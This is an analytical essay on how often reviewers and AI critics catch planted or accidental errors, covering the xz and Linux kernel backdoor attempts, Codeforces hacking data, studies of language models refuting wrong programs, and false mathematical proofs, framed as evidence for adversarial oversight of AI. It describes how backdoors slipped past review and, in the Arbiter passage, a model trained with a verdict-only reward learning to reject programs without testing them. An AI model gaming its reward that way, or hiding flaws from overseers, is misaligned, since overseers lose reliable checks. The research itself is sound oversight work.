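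Wheeler had similar trouble with a separate Python sample that relied on a misleading comment. The text editor showed the disguised code in a different colour, but the difference was so subtle that Wheeler didn't notice it. The organiser of a 2015 JavaScript contest admitted finding it easier to skip over code with a good comment above it. Both cases suggest that reviewers should read a program with its comments removed, or at least not rely on a comment instead of reading the code.

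Practice may help reviewers find hidden bugs. Wheeler found the attacks easier to spot as the work went on, and recommends training reviewers on known examples. But the entries were sorted from hardest to easiest, so some of that improvement would have happened without practice.

### Attempts on real projects

In 2003 someone also tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to gain access, in the Linux kernel, which millions of people use. The change contained a one-character difference that looked like a common typing mistake. Developers were suspicious before they read the code because it had not come through the project's usual channels. A reviewer might have approved the same code in an ordinary submission.

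As an experiment in August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux kernel developers small patches under false names. Each patch appeared to fix a minor problem but was meant to introduce a vulnerability. The researchers called these patches "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a change to a project's code). The developers had not agreed to take part.

Counts of the patches differ because some contained no real bug. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes a report by the news site LWN that the researchers sent five patches from two false accounts. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account. In another, the researchers had misunderstood the code, so the supposed bug was harmless. The other three contained real bugs, and kernel developers accepted none of them, though not always because they had noticed the bug.

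An investigation published by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board in May 2021 found that none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. This is a good result for the reviewers, but there were only three patches. A process that stops only half of such patches would stop all three one time in eight. And if a developer rejects a malicious patch for a reason unrelated to the bug, such as doubting that the patch is needed, the attacker can address that doubt and resubmit it.

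The investigation turned up more evidence about accidental errors than about planted ones. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the board and its helpers checked 435 earlier commits associated with the university. The senior developer Greg Kroah-Hartman then removed 37 of the university's patches from the kernel, and more than 80 developers helped review and repair the code, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. Reviewers had stopped three planted bugs, but through the normal process they had accepted these 37 patches, which their colleagues later judged not good enough to keep. Nobody has shown that any of the 37 was malicious.

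The affair also produced a false alarm about intent. Kroah-Hartman called for a ban on the university's contributions in April 2021 because a newer set of patches looked to him like more of the same experiment. The board later concluded that these patches, though poor, had been submitted in good faith. In the comments on LWN's *An update on the UMN affair* (2021), a reader posting as viro doubted that malicious patches have any recognisable features that make them easier to catch than innocent buggy ones. If that is right, the Minnesota patches show only how well kernel developers catch bugs in general, and reviewers who want to catch saboteurs can do no better than look for bugs of every kind.

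### A backdoor that reviewers could not have seen

The best-known recent case is the backdoor in xz, a set of data compression tools included in most versions of Linux. The backdoor would have let an attacker take control of many internet servers without a password.

The attacker spent years preparing. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful fixes to xz while other accounts pressured its maintainer, Lasse Collin, who had said that long-term mental health problems were limiting his work on the project. One account suggested that he hand xz over to someone more active. Jia Tan's role grew to include the machinery for building and testing the software, according to a timeline by the blogger Maric. In early 2024 Jia Tan used this position to insert the backdoor. The packaged releases that Linux distributors download contained the complete attack, but the public source code lacked a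 crucial part, so even a very careful reader of that code would not have found a working backdoor.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, came across the backdoor in March 2024, about five weeks after the first compromised release. While testing other software, he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and reported it to a public security mailing list. By then the compromised versions had reached some test editions of Linux but not the stable editions that most servers use.

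Freund had a harder time finding the flaw than convincing others of it. Finding it took unusual attentiveness and some luck. Once he published the evidence, other engineers could confirm it by examining the same files, and distributors withdrew the compromised versions within days.

xz was only a partial success for open-source software. Freund could investigate because the code was public, but the project's openness also let a stranger become a trusted maintainer, and no reviewer raised the alarm. The backdoor failed because it made logins slower. A more efficient version might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

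Several other attacks have worked because the software people run can differ from the code they review. In 2015, as ACM Queue recounts, security researchers discovered that someone had posted an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, on Chinese file-sharing sites. It added malicious code to every iPhone app built with it, so a developer could have read every line of their own app without finding anything wrong. In 2020, the Solidity judges made a related point about an entry that depended on replacing a program after experts had audited it, saying that the audit is worthless unless someone checks every replacement.

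More recent attackers have often not tried to disguise their code from reviewers. In July 2025 malicious versions of several popular packages appeared on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. The most widely used, eslint-config-prettier, had 31 million downloads a week, according to the security company JFrog. In 2026 attackers compromised axios, another popular package. *How Root's patching pipeline responds to supply chain attacks* (Kalman, 2026) describes a run of such incidents in which trusted packages carried malicious code for a matter of hours. Kalman's company sells protection against these attacks and so has an interest in stressing them, but the pattern matters because many projects install new versions automatically. An attacker may therefore need to stay hidden only until enough computers have downloaded the package, and a reviewer who would find the code in a day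 is too late.

### The backdoors that nobody has found

Known cases may understate how long backdoors last, because they include only the backdoors people have discovered. Freund found the one in xz in about five weeks, and the npm attacks lasted hours. But backdoors are easiest to discover when they slow a computer down or attack thousands of users at once. One that its owner uses twice a year against selected targets gives people much less to notice.

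Reviewers at the network equipment maker Juniper found a real backdoor by reading the code, which is rare, but it took them about three years. In December 2015 the company announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in its firewalls that could let an attacker decrypt private traffic. Some of the affected versions dated back to 2012.

The list of known backdoors omits those that nobody has discovered, and also those that people have discovered but mistaken for accidents. When someone finds a planted bug that looks like an ordinary mistake, the developers fix it and list it as an ordinary vulnerability. Some of the thousands of vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied could be sabotage, and nobody could tell which.

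An attacker may not need to hide a bug especially well. Half of the accidental vulnerabilities in that study survived for nearly three years, although nobody had tried to conceal them. If a planted vulnerability lasts as long, the attacker can use it for years before anyone else learns of it. It would probably last longer, since the attacker can choose where to put it.

A better estimate would require planting bugs in real projects and counting how many the reviewers catch during their normal work. The Minnesota researchers tried this without consent, and withdrew their paper after the outcry. In the discussion below LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), readers compared the experiment with the fake phishing emails that many companies send to their own staff. One pointed out that senior managers authorise such tests and that employees have usually agreed to monitoring. A company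 could plant bugs in its own software on the same terms, provided that someone kept a list and removed them before release. The reviewers would have their usual deadlines and would not know which of several hundred changes contained a planted bug. The detection rate would still apply only to bugs that the company's testers could think of.

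## How often do programmers and AI models break wrong solutions in programming contests?

Programming contests give a rough count of the bugs that reviewers miss, which companies rarely have. On Codeforces, a contest website, contestants can earn points by proving that a rival's program is wrong. Codeforces then runs final tests on the remaining programs, and these tests expose many of the errors that rivals overlooked. Researchers have also given wrong contest programs to AI models to see whether a model that can solve a problem can also refute a wrong solution to it.

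### How a hack works

A contest problem states exactly which inputs a program must handle and what it must output. For example, a problem from 2014 called Removing Columns gives a table of letters with at most 100 rows and 100 columns. The program has to find the smallest number of columns to delete so that the rows are in alphabetical order.

In a standard round, a contestant can attack a rival's solution as follows:

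1. The contestant submits their own solution, and Codeforces immediately runs it on a limited set of preliminary tests.
2. If it passes, the contestant can lock the problem. They can no longer correct their own solution, but they can now read those of the few dozen rivals in the same "room".
3. If they spot an error, they submit an input that they expect to make the rival's program fail. Contestants call this a hack.
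4. Codeforces checks that the input follows the problem's rules, runs the rival's program on it and compares the result with that of a correct solution.
5. If the rival's program gives a wrong answer, crashes or takes too long, the hacker gains 100 points and the rival loses credit for the solution. If the program survives, the hacker loses 50 points.
6. After the contest, Codeforces runs every surviving solution on a larger set of final tests, which includes the successful hacks.

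Educational rounds, which serve as practice, add an open hacking phase. It lasts up to 12 hours after the contest, according to *Codehacks*, a study of hacking records (Hort and Moonen, 2025). Hacks in this phase neither earn nor lose points.

A hack is a checkable counterexample. If the program fails on it, the hack counts, so the hacker doesn't have to explain the error or persuade a judge, and the rival can't argue. Contests can work this way because each problem has precise rules for valid inputs and a trusted solution to compare against, which most real software lacks. Hacking statistics are therefore evidence about how hard it is to find errors, and are almost unaffected by how hard it is to convince people of them.

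The points also affect which solutions people attack. If *p* is the probability that a hack succeeds, the expected gain is 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above one third. Contestants who want to win therefore have a reason to leave alone solutions that look only slightly suspicious.

### Many hacks succeed, but most wrong solutions survive

Hort and Moonen found records of 1,002,339 hacking attempts on Codeforces, and 393,382 of them (about two in five) succeeded. Roughly 15% of the attempts used an input that broke the problem's rules, and about half of the rest succeeded. Most successful hacks made the program give a wrong answer, and about a fifth made it exceed the time limit.

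This success rate is different from the detection rate. A contestant who attacks one solution and breaks it has a success rate of 100%, even if 20 other wrong solutions in the room go unnoticed. Counting the solutions that failed only in the final tests gives a better estimate of the detection rate, because these were wrong and no rival had broken them.

A Codeforces user posting as kostka published such counts for Division 2 of Round 283, held in 2014, and similar counts exist for Division 1, where the higher-rated contestants compete. The divisions are easy to compare because they shared three problems. The table leaves out one of these, Distributing Parts, because nobody hacked a solution to it in either division.

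| Problem | Division | Hacking attempts | Solutions hacked | Failed only in final tests | Success per attempt | Share of wrong solutions hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing Columns | 1 | 129 | 54 | 112 | 42% | 32.5% |
| Removing Columns | 2 | 42 | 5 | 274 | 12% | 1.8% |
| Tennis Game | 1 | 77 | 24 | 50 | 31% | 32.4% |
| Tennis Game | 2 | 3 | 1 | 25 | 33% | 3.8% |

On Tennis Game, about a third of attempts succeeded in each division. But Division 2 contestants made only three attempts, so they caught about 4% of the wrong solutions, while Division 1 contestants caught 32%.

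On Removing Columns, the stronger contestants made more attempts and succeeded more often, probably in part because they were more skilled and in part because they had more time left for hacking. The problem was the first and easiest in Division 1 and the third in Division 2. The first successful hack came after 15 minutes in Division 1 and after 55 minutes in Division 2, where many people were presumably still working on their own solutions.

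Division 2 contestants lost a net 2,850 points by hacking. Across all problems, they made 84 valid attempts, and nine succeeded. On the easiest problem, they made 49 attempts, valid or not, and none succeeded. Only 18 of the 2,211 solutions to that problem that reached the final tests were wrong (under 1%), so nearly every target was a correct program.

Less experienced contestants can do much better when many people make the same mistake. In another Division 2 round, rivals hacked 149 of the 489 wrong solutions to one problem, or about 30%. More than half of those hacks used the largest input the rules allowed, which made slow programs run out of time. On three other problems in the round, rivals hacked only 5% to 8% of the wrong solutions.

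These percentages probably understate what people could find under better conditions. A round lasts only a few hours, and contestants spend most of that time on their own solutions. They can see another contestant's solution only if they are in the same room and have locked the problem. The preliminary tests, which were unusually strong in Round 283, have already removed the cruder errors. But the final tests can miss errors too, so the true number of wrong solutions is somewhat higher than the table shows. Contestants were also trying to write correct programs and had no reason to hide errors.

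Experts who know that a program is wrong do far better than hackers in live contests. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) asked two experienced Codeforces contestants to break wrong solutions to 20 problems. On average, they broke 93.3% of the solutions. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that hackers miss many errors they could find.

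### The gap between solving and refuting in early 2025

AI models did not match those experts. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) built REFUTE, a collection of 324 wrong programs, each for a different problem, from Codeforces contests held between January 2024 and January 2025. A model received the problem and the wrong program, and had to write a short script that printed an input on which the program failed. The researchers checked the result automatically, much as Codeforces does.

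The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, broke fewer than 9% of the programs. Letting it run code and try again did not help. Yet the researchers estimate that the same model could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch. This looks like strong evidence that refuting a solution can be harder than producing one, contrary to the common view that checking is easier. Other researchers still cite the result, and *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a paper on refuting mathematical claims, describes it as a sharp asymmetry.

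But the two figures are not directly comparable. Sinha and colleagues estimated the solving rate from ratings instead of asking the models to solve the problems. They used a formula like the one used in chess. If a model has rating *r* and a problem has rating *p*, the estimated chance that the model solves it is 1 / (1 + 10^((*p* − *r*)/400)). A model has a 50% chance on a problem with its own rating, and about a 9% chance on one rated 400 points higher. The average over all 324 problems is 48%. This estimate could be too high or too low if a model is unusually good or bad at these particular problems.

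The choice of wrong programs matters more. Most problems had many wrong solutions, and Sinha and colleagues picked ones that were hard to break. They favored programs that had passed all the original tests before someone hacked them, then programs that had passed many tests, and gave a small bonus to those by expert authors. They also dropped the easiest problems and removed 58 programs that randomly generated inputs could break within a minute. So they compared a model's ability to solve a typical problem in the set with its ability to break one of the subtlest wrong solutions to it.

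Yang and colleagues also used Codeforces problems from 2024, but chose wrong solutions with a wider range of difficulty. The best model they tested, Qwen3-32B, broke 43.8% of them. Even GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, broke 31.7%. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different models, but the choice of wrong solutions probably explains much of the low score on REFUTE.

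Selection can't explain everything, though. In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models a correct solution alongside the wrong one. If a model had struggled only because it couldn't solve the problem, its score should have risen a lot. But o3-mini's score rose only from 8.6% to 9.3%, so even with both programs it usually couldn't find an input on which they differed.

The models also produced many false counterexamples. In one version of the test, they wrote a simple but slow solution, ran it and the wrong program on many random inputs, and reported any difference. On average, 35% of these searches ended with an invalid counterexample, usually because the model's own solution was wrong. A critic needs to know the right answer to recognise a failure, and can get that answer wrong. Basili and Selby's human testers also had trouble recognising failures, and overlooked almost a third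 of those that their tests had made visible.

### Measuring both abilities directly

A fairer comparison would have the same models both solve problems and refute solutions. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Problem Solving*, using the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese programming site that lets users hack each other's solutions. They gave eight models 672 problems to solve and two sets of wrong programs to break: 479 that had failed the site's standard tests, and 1,046 that had passed those tests before a user hacked them.

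All eight models broke wrong programs more often than they solved problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 39% of the problems in one attempt and broke 61% of the programs with obvious errors and 44% of those with subtle ones. Weaker models scored much lower but showed the same pattern.

This reverses the result from REFUTE, but the two tasks again used different mixtures of problems. Many problems in the solving task were exceptionally hard, which lowered the solving rate. Xu and colleagues also report results by difficulty, including some for a ninth model, GPT-5.2. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, then the percentage of subtly wrong programs refuted.

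| Problem difficulty | Gemini 3 Pro (solved / refuted) | GPT-5.2, high reasoning (solved / refuted) | GPT-OSS-120B (solved / refuted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94 / 88 | 89 / 88 | 78 / 58 |
| Medium | 80 / 63 | 77 / 76 | 40 / 36 |
| Hard | 47 / 45 | 51 / 56 | 12 / 19 |
| Hardest | 19 / 31 | 27 / 51 | 2 / 12 |

On easy problems, writing a correct solution was at least as easy as refuting a wrong one, but on the hardest problems refuting was much easier. One likely reason is that an error in a simple program must be quite obscure to get past the standard tests. A very hard problem may require the solver to invent a new method, while the refuter still needs only one input that makes the program fail.

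Memorisation may also have affected the comparison. The models solved fewer of the recent problems than of older ones with similar difficulty ratings, which suggests that they had memorised some published solutions. Their refutation scores stayed about the same over time. Without memorised solutions, refuting would probably look even easier compared with solving.

Gemini 3 Pro broke 60% of the subtly wrong programs for problems it had solved and 30% for problems it had failed to solve. The second figure is especially useful for adversarial oversight because it measures how often a critic can find errors in work it couldn't have done itself. It is encouraging that a weaker critic can find some of these errors, but at this rate it would miss most of the errors in the work that people most need help checking.

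Some errors were also harder to prove than others. Gemini refuted 46% of the wrong programs for problems with a single correct answer, but only 28% of those for problems that accept many answers, where it had to find an input for which the program's output matched none of the acceptable answers. Programs that were too slow on some inputs were also harder to refute than programs that gave wrong answers. Much real work has no single correct answer, so critics may find it harder to prove errors there.

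A model may also find an error without being able to demonstrate it. Xu and colleagues gave Gemini 216 subtly wrong programs and asked it to repair each one and to find an input that broke it. In 42 cases Gemini repaired the program but couldn't find such an input, and in 37 others it found one but couldn't repair the program. A scheme that rewards critics only for counterexamples would give no credit for the 42 repairs.

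### What repeated attempts can achieve

Contestants lose points for a failed hack in a live contest, but an overseer can let an AI model try hundreds of times and keep only the attempts that work. Gemini 3 Pro broke 93 of 100 subtly wrong programs when Xu and colleagues gave it 100 independent attempts at each. In another test, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well with ten separate attempts as with ten turns in which it saw the result of each failed attempt before trying again.

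This works because a computer can discard the failed attempts with very little computation. If a critic wrote 100 verbal criticisms and only one was right, a human judge would have to read them all and might well pick a wrong one. A detection rate of 93% with a hundred checked attempts therefore gives little reason to expect a similar rate in fields without checkable counterexamples.

Repeated attempts also have limits. One of the seven programs that survived failed only when a number calculated from many parts of the input was divisible by a particular nine-digit prime, which is true of almost no inputs. A human hacker had found the error, which was an accident as far as anyone knows, but a model that didn't understand how the program combined those parts could guess for a very long time without triggering it.

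Xu and colleagues estimate that checking a year's 100,000 submissions to UOJ with a cheap model would cost around $100,000, or about a dollar each. Ordinary tests cost less than $500. But a software company could easily afford a dollar to check a small, critical piece of code.

Xu and colleagues then tried to break programs that nobody knew to be wrong. They randomly chose 4,854 solutions that had received full marks and gave GPT-OSS-120B ten attempts to break each one. It broke 200, or about 4%. With more attempts on another set, which favoured problems with a history of hacks, it broke more than 10%. The site's system confirmed the failures, and some students corrected their programs after hearing about them.

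The other experiments include only errors that someone had already found, a weakness this one avoids. It shows that at least 4% of apparently correct solutions were wrong. Nobody knows how many errors remain in the rest, so even this experiment can't give a complete detection rate.

### Newer models and false alarms

AI models have quickly become better at breaking wrong programs. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a model examine a wrong program, run experiments on it and then choose among several kinds of test input. The system broke 64.8% of the programs when it used DeepSeek V3.2 and 51.4% when it used GPT-5-Mini. These programs had passed one collection of tests but failed the official ones, so they were probably easier to break than those in REFUTE.

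The model's ability to reason mattered more than most of the system's other parts. When Shi and colleagues turned off DeepSeek's extended reasoning, its success rate fell to 23.8%. With GPT-5-Mini, removing individual parts of the system lowered the success rate by at most about five percentage points, to 46.6%.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report higher scores in *Beyond the Verdict*. They reused the incorrect programs from UOJ, so their results are directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues. GPT-OSS-120B, which both teams tested, broke about 20% of the subtly wrong programs in each study. GPT-5.5 broke 77% of them in a single attempt, without running any code, and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 44% in the earlier study.

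The gap reported in 2025 has therefore not held up as a general rule. GPT-5.5 broke three-quarters of the subtly wrong solutions from UOJ, a site known for very hard problems, so it is not poor at refutation. It might still do badly on REFUTE, whose programs were selected more strictly, and Deng and colleagues did not measure how many of the UOJ problems it could solve.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether models recognise correct programs, which the other studies of refutation mostly left out. They assembled 900 programs, one third of them correct, for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. On the harder problems, GPT-5.5 identified about 96% of the wrong programs but rejected about 20% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected about 32% of the correct programs.

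These false alarms would be a serious problem where most programs are correct. If 4% of programs were wrong, as in the random sample from UOJ, and GPT-5.5 performed as it did here, only about one in six of its rejections would be correct. Requiring a working counterexample for each rejection would remove the false alarms, and GPT-5.5 would still have caught 92% of the wrong programs in this test.

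The same requirement mattered in training. Deng and colleagues trained a smaller model, Arbiter, to judge programs and explain their errors. In an early version, they rewarded it only for giving the right verdict. Because 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model learned to reject programs almost without testing them, and its accuracy on new programs stayed below 60%. The researchers then changed the rewards so that the model got most of the credit for rejecting a wrong program only if it gave an input that broke the program. This could be checked automatically, and it was enough to correct the excess rejections. The trained model broke 63% of the wrong programs across all their tests, compared with 41% before training.

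A critic can produce a working counterexample without understanding the error. Three competitive programmers examined 400 of Arbiter's explanations. Arbiter had given a working counterexample with 72% of the correct explanations, but also with 10% of those that were wrong or too vague to be useful. Horn's mistaken account of one of the vote-counting programs was a similar case.

Even an imperfect critic can help a solver. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, GPT-OSS-120B would have scored about 385 points on average with Arbiter's help, enough for a gold medal. With only the official scores as feedback, it would have scored about 335, below the gold threshold of 361. Both versions had the same limit on submissions, though Arbiter's reviews did not count towards it. *Solvita*, a problem-solving system by Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), also includes an agent that attacks proposed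 solutions. The system raised GPT-5.4's success rate on one set of problems from 40% to 82%, but it has three other main parts, so the attacking agent accounts for only part of the gain.

### Errors that contestants inserted on purpose

Almost all the errors in these studies were accidents. The main exception is 21 programs that Sinha and colleagues removed from REFUTE. The programmers who wrote them had added code that gave a wrong answer only when the input contained one particular, unlikely number. Sinha and colleagues suspect that these programmers wanted someone to hack the programs, since hackers earn points.

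Random testing was almost useless against these programs because a random input would hardly ever contain the number that triggered the error. They had all survived the filter that removed programs with easily triggered errors. But an expert could identify them by reading the code, and the researchers considered the inserted parts obvious enough for an AI model to do the same. As with the vote-counting programs that cheated only on election day, reading could expose a fault that testing would probably miss.

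However, these contestants had little reason to disguise what they had done. Their programs only had to pass the preliminary tests, and an obvious error was no drawback if they wanted someone to hack the program. If another contestant deliberately inserted an error that looked like an ordinary mistake, the expert would have had no reason to remove the program, and it would still be among the 324 in REFUTE that the researchers treated as honest failures.

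## How often do mathematicians and AI graders accept a false proof?

Each step in a mathematical proof should follow from the steps before it. One step that doesn't follow makes the proof invalid, so a critic has to find only one error, while the author has to get every step right. The critic also needs no laboratory or outside data. Greiffenhagen (2024) points out in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* that a mathematician can in principle replicate a paper just by reading it.

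A wrong contest program always fails on some input, but there may be no counterexample to a bad proof's conclusion, because that conclusion may be true. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) used a short argument that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. This theorem is true, so it has no counterexample, but the argument relies on the false claim that every number leaving a remainder of 1 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 21 is a counterexample to that claim, since its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave a remainder of 3.

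Many bad steps in a proof are bad only because the author hasn't shown why they hold. If the critic objects that such a step doesn't follow and the author answers that it is obvious, the judge can't run a test to settle the dispute.

### Omitted steps and trusted authors

Mathematicians leave out steps on purpose, since a proof with every detail would be too long to read. They write "it is easy to see that" and expect colleagues to fill in the rest. An error may lie in one of the missing steps. The Fields Medalist Vladimir Voevodsky described such a case in his talk *Univalent Foundations* (2014). Soon after Spencer Bloch published an important paper in 1986, a colleague found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma. A new proof appeared in 1993 and replaced one paragraph with 30 pages.

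Few journal referees check everything in a paper. Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and eight publishers' employees. Often a paper has only one referee, who usually knows the author's name and considers their reputation. Referees tend to concentrate on a few key places and on anything that looks suspicious, rather than reading line by line. They rarely find a plain mistake. More often they reach a step they can't follow and ask the author to explain it, which usually solves the problem but occasionally leads the author to withdraw the paper.

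Fully checking a proof can take months. Two referees spent a whole summer on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and emailed him questions every day. Few papers receive that much attention, and few people know enough to check a proof that closely.

### What readers accept

Students are poor at spotting false proofs. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, gave eight undergraduates four short arguments for the claim that if *n*² is divisible by 3, then so is *n*. The researchers considered only one of the arguments valid. The students' first judgments were right 46% of the time, wrong 25%, and otherwise unsure. After rereading the arguments and answering an interviewer's questions, they were right 81% of the time, though the interviewer no longer accepted "unsure" as an answer. This was only slightly better than the 75% a student would have scored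 by rejecting all four arguments without reading them.

The students did worst on an argument that proved the converse, showing that if *n* is divisible by 3, then so is *n*². Only two of the eight rejected it at first. Most of its lines are correct on their own, and Selden and Selden observed that students mainly checked individual lines instead of the argument's structure.

Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians. Three of the six contained clear mistakes, and the validity of the other three was open to dispute.

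| Argument | Clear mistake? | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confuses what it assumes with what it must prove | Yes | 0 | 9 |
| Proves the converse | Yes | 0 | 11 |
| Uses the false claim about prime factors | Yes | 0 | 8 |
| Sound idea, awkwardly presented | No | 7 | 11 |
| Skips the main step | No | 5 | 4 |
| Finds an integral by taking a limit | No | 6 | 11 |

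The mathematicians rejected the clearly false arguments every time, while the undergraduates rejected them 48% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Both groups took roughly the same time to read. Eye tracking showed that the mathematicians spent a smaller share of their reading time on formulae and moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, apparently to work out why one followed from the other.

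The mathematicians' perfect score on three elementary arguments suggests that experts rarely miss a plain error in a short proof when asked to look for one. They may not do as well on a research paper.

They disagreed about the other three arguments, and an earlier experiment helps explain why. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged the argument that skips the main step. Five rejected it, two accepted it and one could not decide. All eight had noticed the gap and knew a standard theorem that would fill it. They disagreed about whether the student who had supposedly written the argument was entitled to use that theorem without saying so.

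A critic can find a real gap in a proof and still fail to convince the judge. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research mathematicians judged one argument from undergraduate calculus and disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds after seeing a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. This is a problem for any scheme that expects a judge to side with whoever points out a flaw, although some of these judges may have understood the objection and thought it too minor to matter.

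Such disputes may be uncommon for ordinary proofs. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but largely agreed about those that used standard methods. They also knew that colleagues might not share their view of the two unusual arguments.

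The eight mathematicians in Weber's recordings considered 225 individual steps, including some from more advanced arguments, and accepted 122 of them at once without comment. They initially doubted another 77 but then found a reason to accept them. In 12 of these cases, the reason was only that the claim held in the examples they tried, and in two of those 12 they tried a single example. A mathematician who knows the subject can often guess correctly from a few examples whether a claim is true in general. But someone who wanted to mislead that mathematician would need a claim that fails only in unusual cases, like the contest programs that gave a wrong answer for only one unlikely number.

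Some readers are more trusting of proofs in unfamiliar fields. One of Weber's participants said of such proofs that "my inclination would probably be just to believe it", especially if they were in print. But another checked every step in such fields because intuition didn't help there.

The author's identity matters too. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) showed nine mathematicians three proofs with small omissions and said that a colleague had presented them in a lecture. Most of the mathematicians accepted the proofs. When the researchers then attributed the same proofs to a student, the mathematicians became more critical. Everyone saw the colleague's version first, so part of the change may come from reading the proofs a second time. Some participants also thought that a lecturer might leave gaps to make students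 think. But one admitted having assumed that the colleague's proofs would be correct.

### False proofs that lasted for years

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions always differ. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, another mathematician read the paper before publication and even simplified parts of it. Kempe received great acclaim, and the proof was accepted for 11 years until Percy Heawood showed that it was wrong.

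Kempe's method coloured every region but one, then freed a colour for the last region by swapping two colours along a chain of its neighbours. When five regions surrounded the last one, Kempe made two such swaps. Heawood showed that making both at once does not always work, as *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* explains. Each swap works alone, so a reader who checked them one at a time would have found no error.

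The four colour theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with 1,200 hours of computer time, so no map needs five colours. Critics therefore could not refute Kempe's proof with a single counterexample and had to find the bad step. Once Heawood had found it, convincing people was easy. Kempe himself reported the error to the London Mathematical Society and said that he could not repair it.

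Voevodsky had two similar experiences. The first concerned a paper he wrote in 1992–93, which several groups of mathematicians studied in seminars and used in their own work. None of them noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky discovered the mistake about seven years later, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne, another leading mathematician, took notes and checked every step. The lemma was false as stated, but a weaker one was enough for all its applications. Voevodsky thought the mistake had gone unnoticed because a technical argument that comes from a trusted author and resembles correct ones is "hardly ever checked in detail".

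The second error, in a theorem that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published in 1989, lasted 24 years. In 1998 Carlos Simpson released what he claimed was a counterexample, but he could not say where their proof went wrong. The counterexample was itself advanced mathematics, so it could also have contained a mistake. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky did not accept that the theorem was false until the autumn of 2013.

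Judging this counterexample took as much expertise as judging the proof, whereas in a programming contest a computer would have settled the dispute within seconds. Simpson's argument still led other researchers to doubt the theorem and stop using it, although nobody publicly challenged its authors. An overseer could likewise decline to rely on a disputed answer without knowing which side is right.

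These are accidental errors in work that many people read closely. The editors in Greiffenhagen's study believed that mathematicians would eventually find the mistakes in important papers, but that leaves open whether anyone finds the mistakes in the rest. Nobody has a reliable base rate for errors in published mathematics, though a book from 1935 lists 500 of them by 330 mathematicians, and a former editor once said, partly as a joke, that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed.

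### AI models as graders

AI models can now write far more proofs than mathematicians have time to read, so researchers have begun to test whether models can also check them. Olympiad problems suit these tests because each has an agreed marking scheme. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions for graders to mark from 0 to 7.

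Two human experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. None of the 20 AI models tested agreed with the human marks that well. The researchers' method, in which a model first argues for each possible mark and then judges which argument is fairest, reduced the grading error by 14% compared with an earlier AI grader.

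*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models' marks were closer to those of human graders when the models first studied reference solutions and drew up a marking scheme. But an overseer checking the first proof of a new theorem has no reference solution.

Some other AI graders seem to do better than this. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that marks from a grader built for olympiad-style proofs had a correlation of 0.87 with human experts' marks across 170 experimental AI systems, but its developers recommend using it alongside human checking. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 for an automatic grader. It warns that the grader can be less accurate on proofs written by AI, although the grader's marks were close to those of human experts in the study's own test.

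A high correlation doesn't guarantee a high detection rate. A grader that gave every solution one point too many would have a perfect correlation with the experts and would still pass some proofs that they had failed. A grader can also give the correct mark without finding the error, if it deducts the points for something else.

Tests on research-level proofs measure errors more directly. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) collected 21 proofs answering questions from First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians set problems from their own research. Experts had already judged the proofs and found 10 invalid. When Sun asked an AI model to assess each proof as a whole, it caught 8 of those 10. The two it missed made false claims about unfamiliar mathematics look rigorous.

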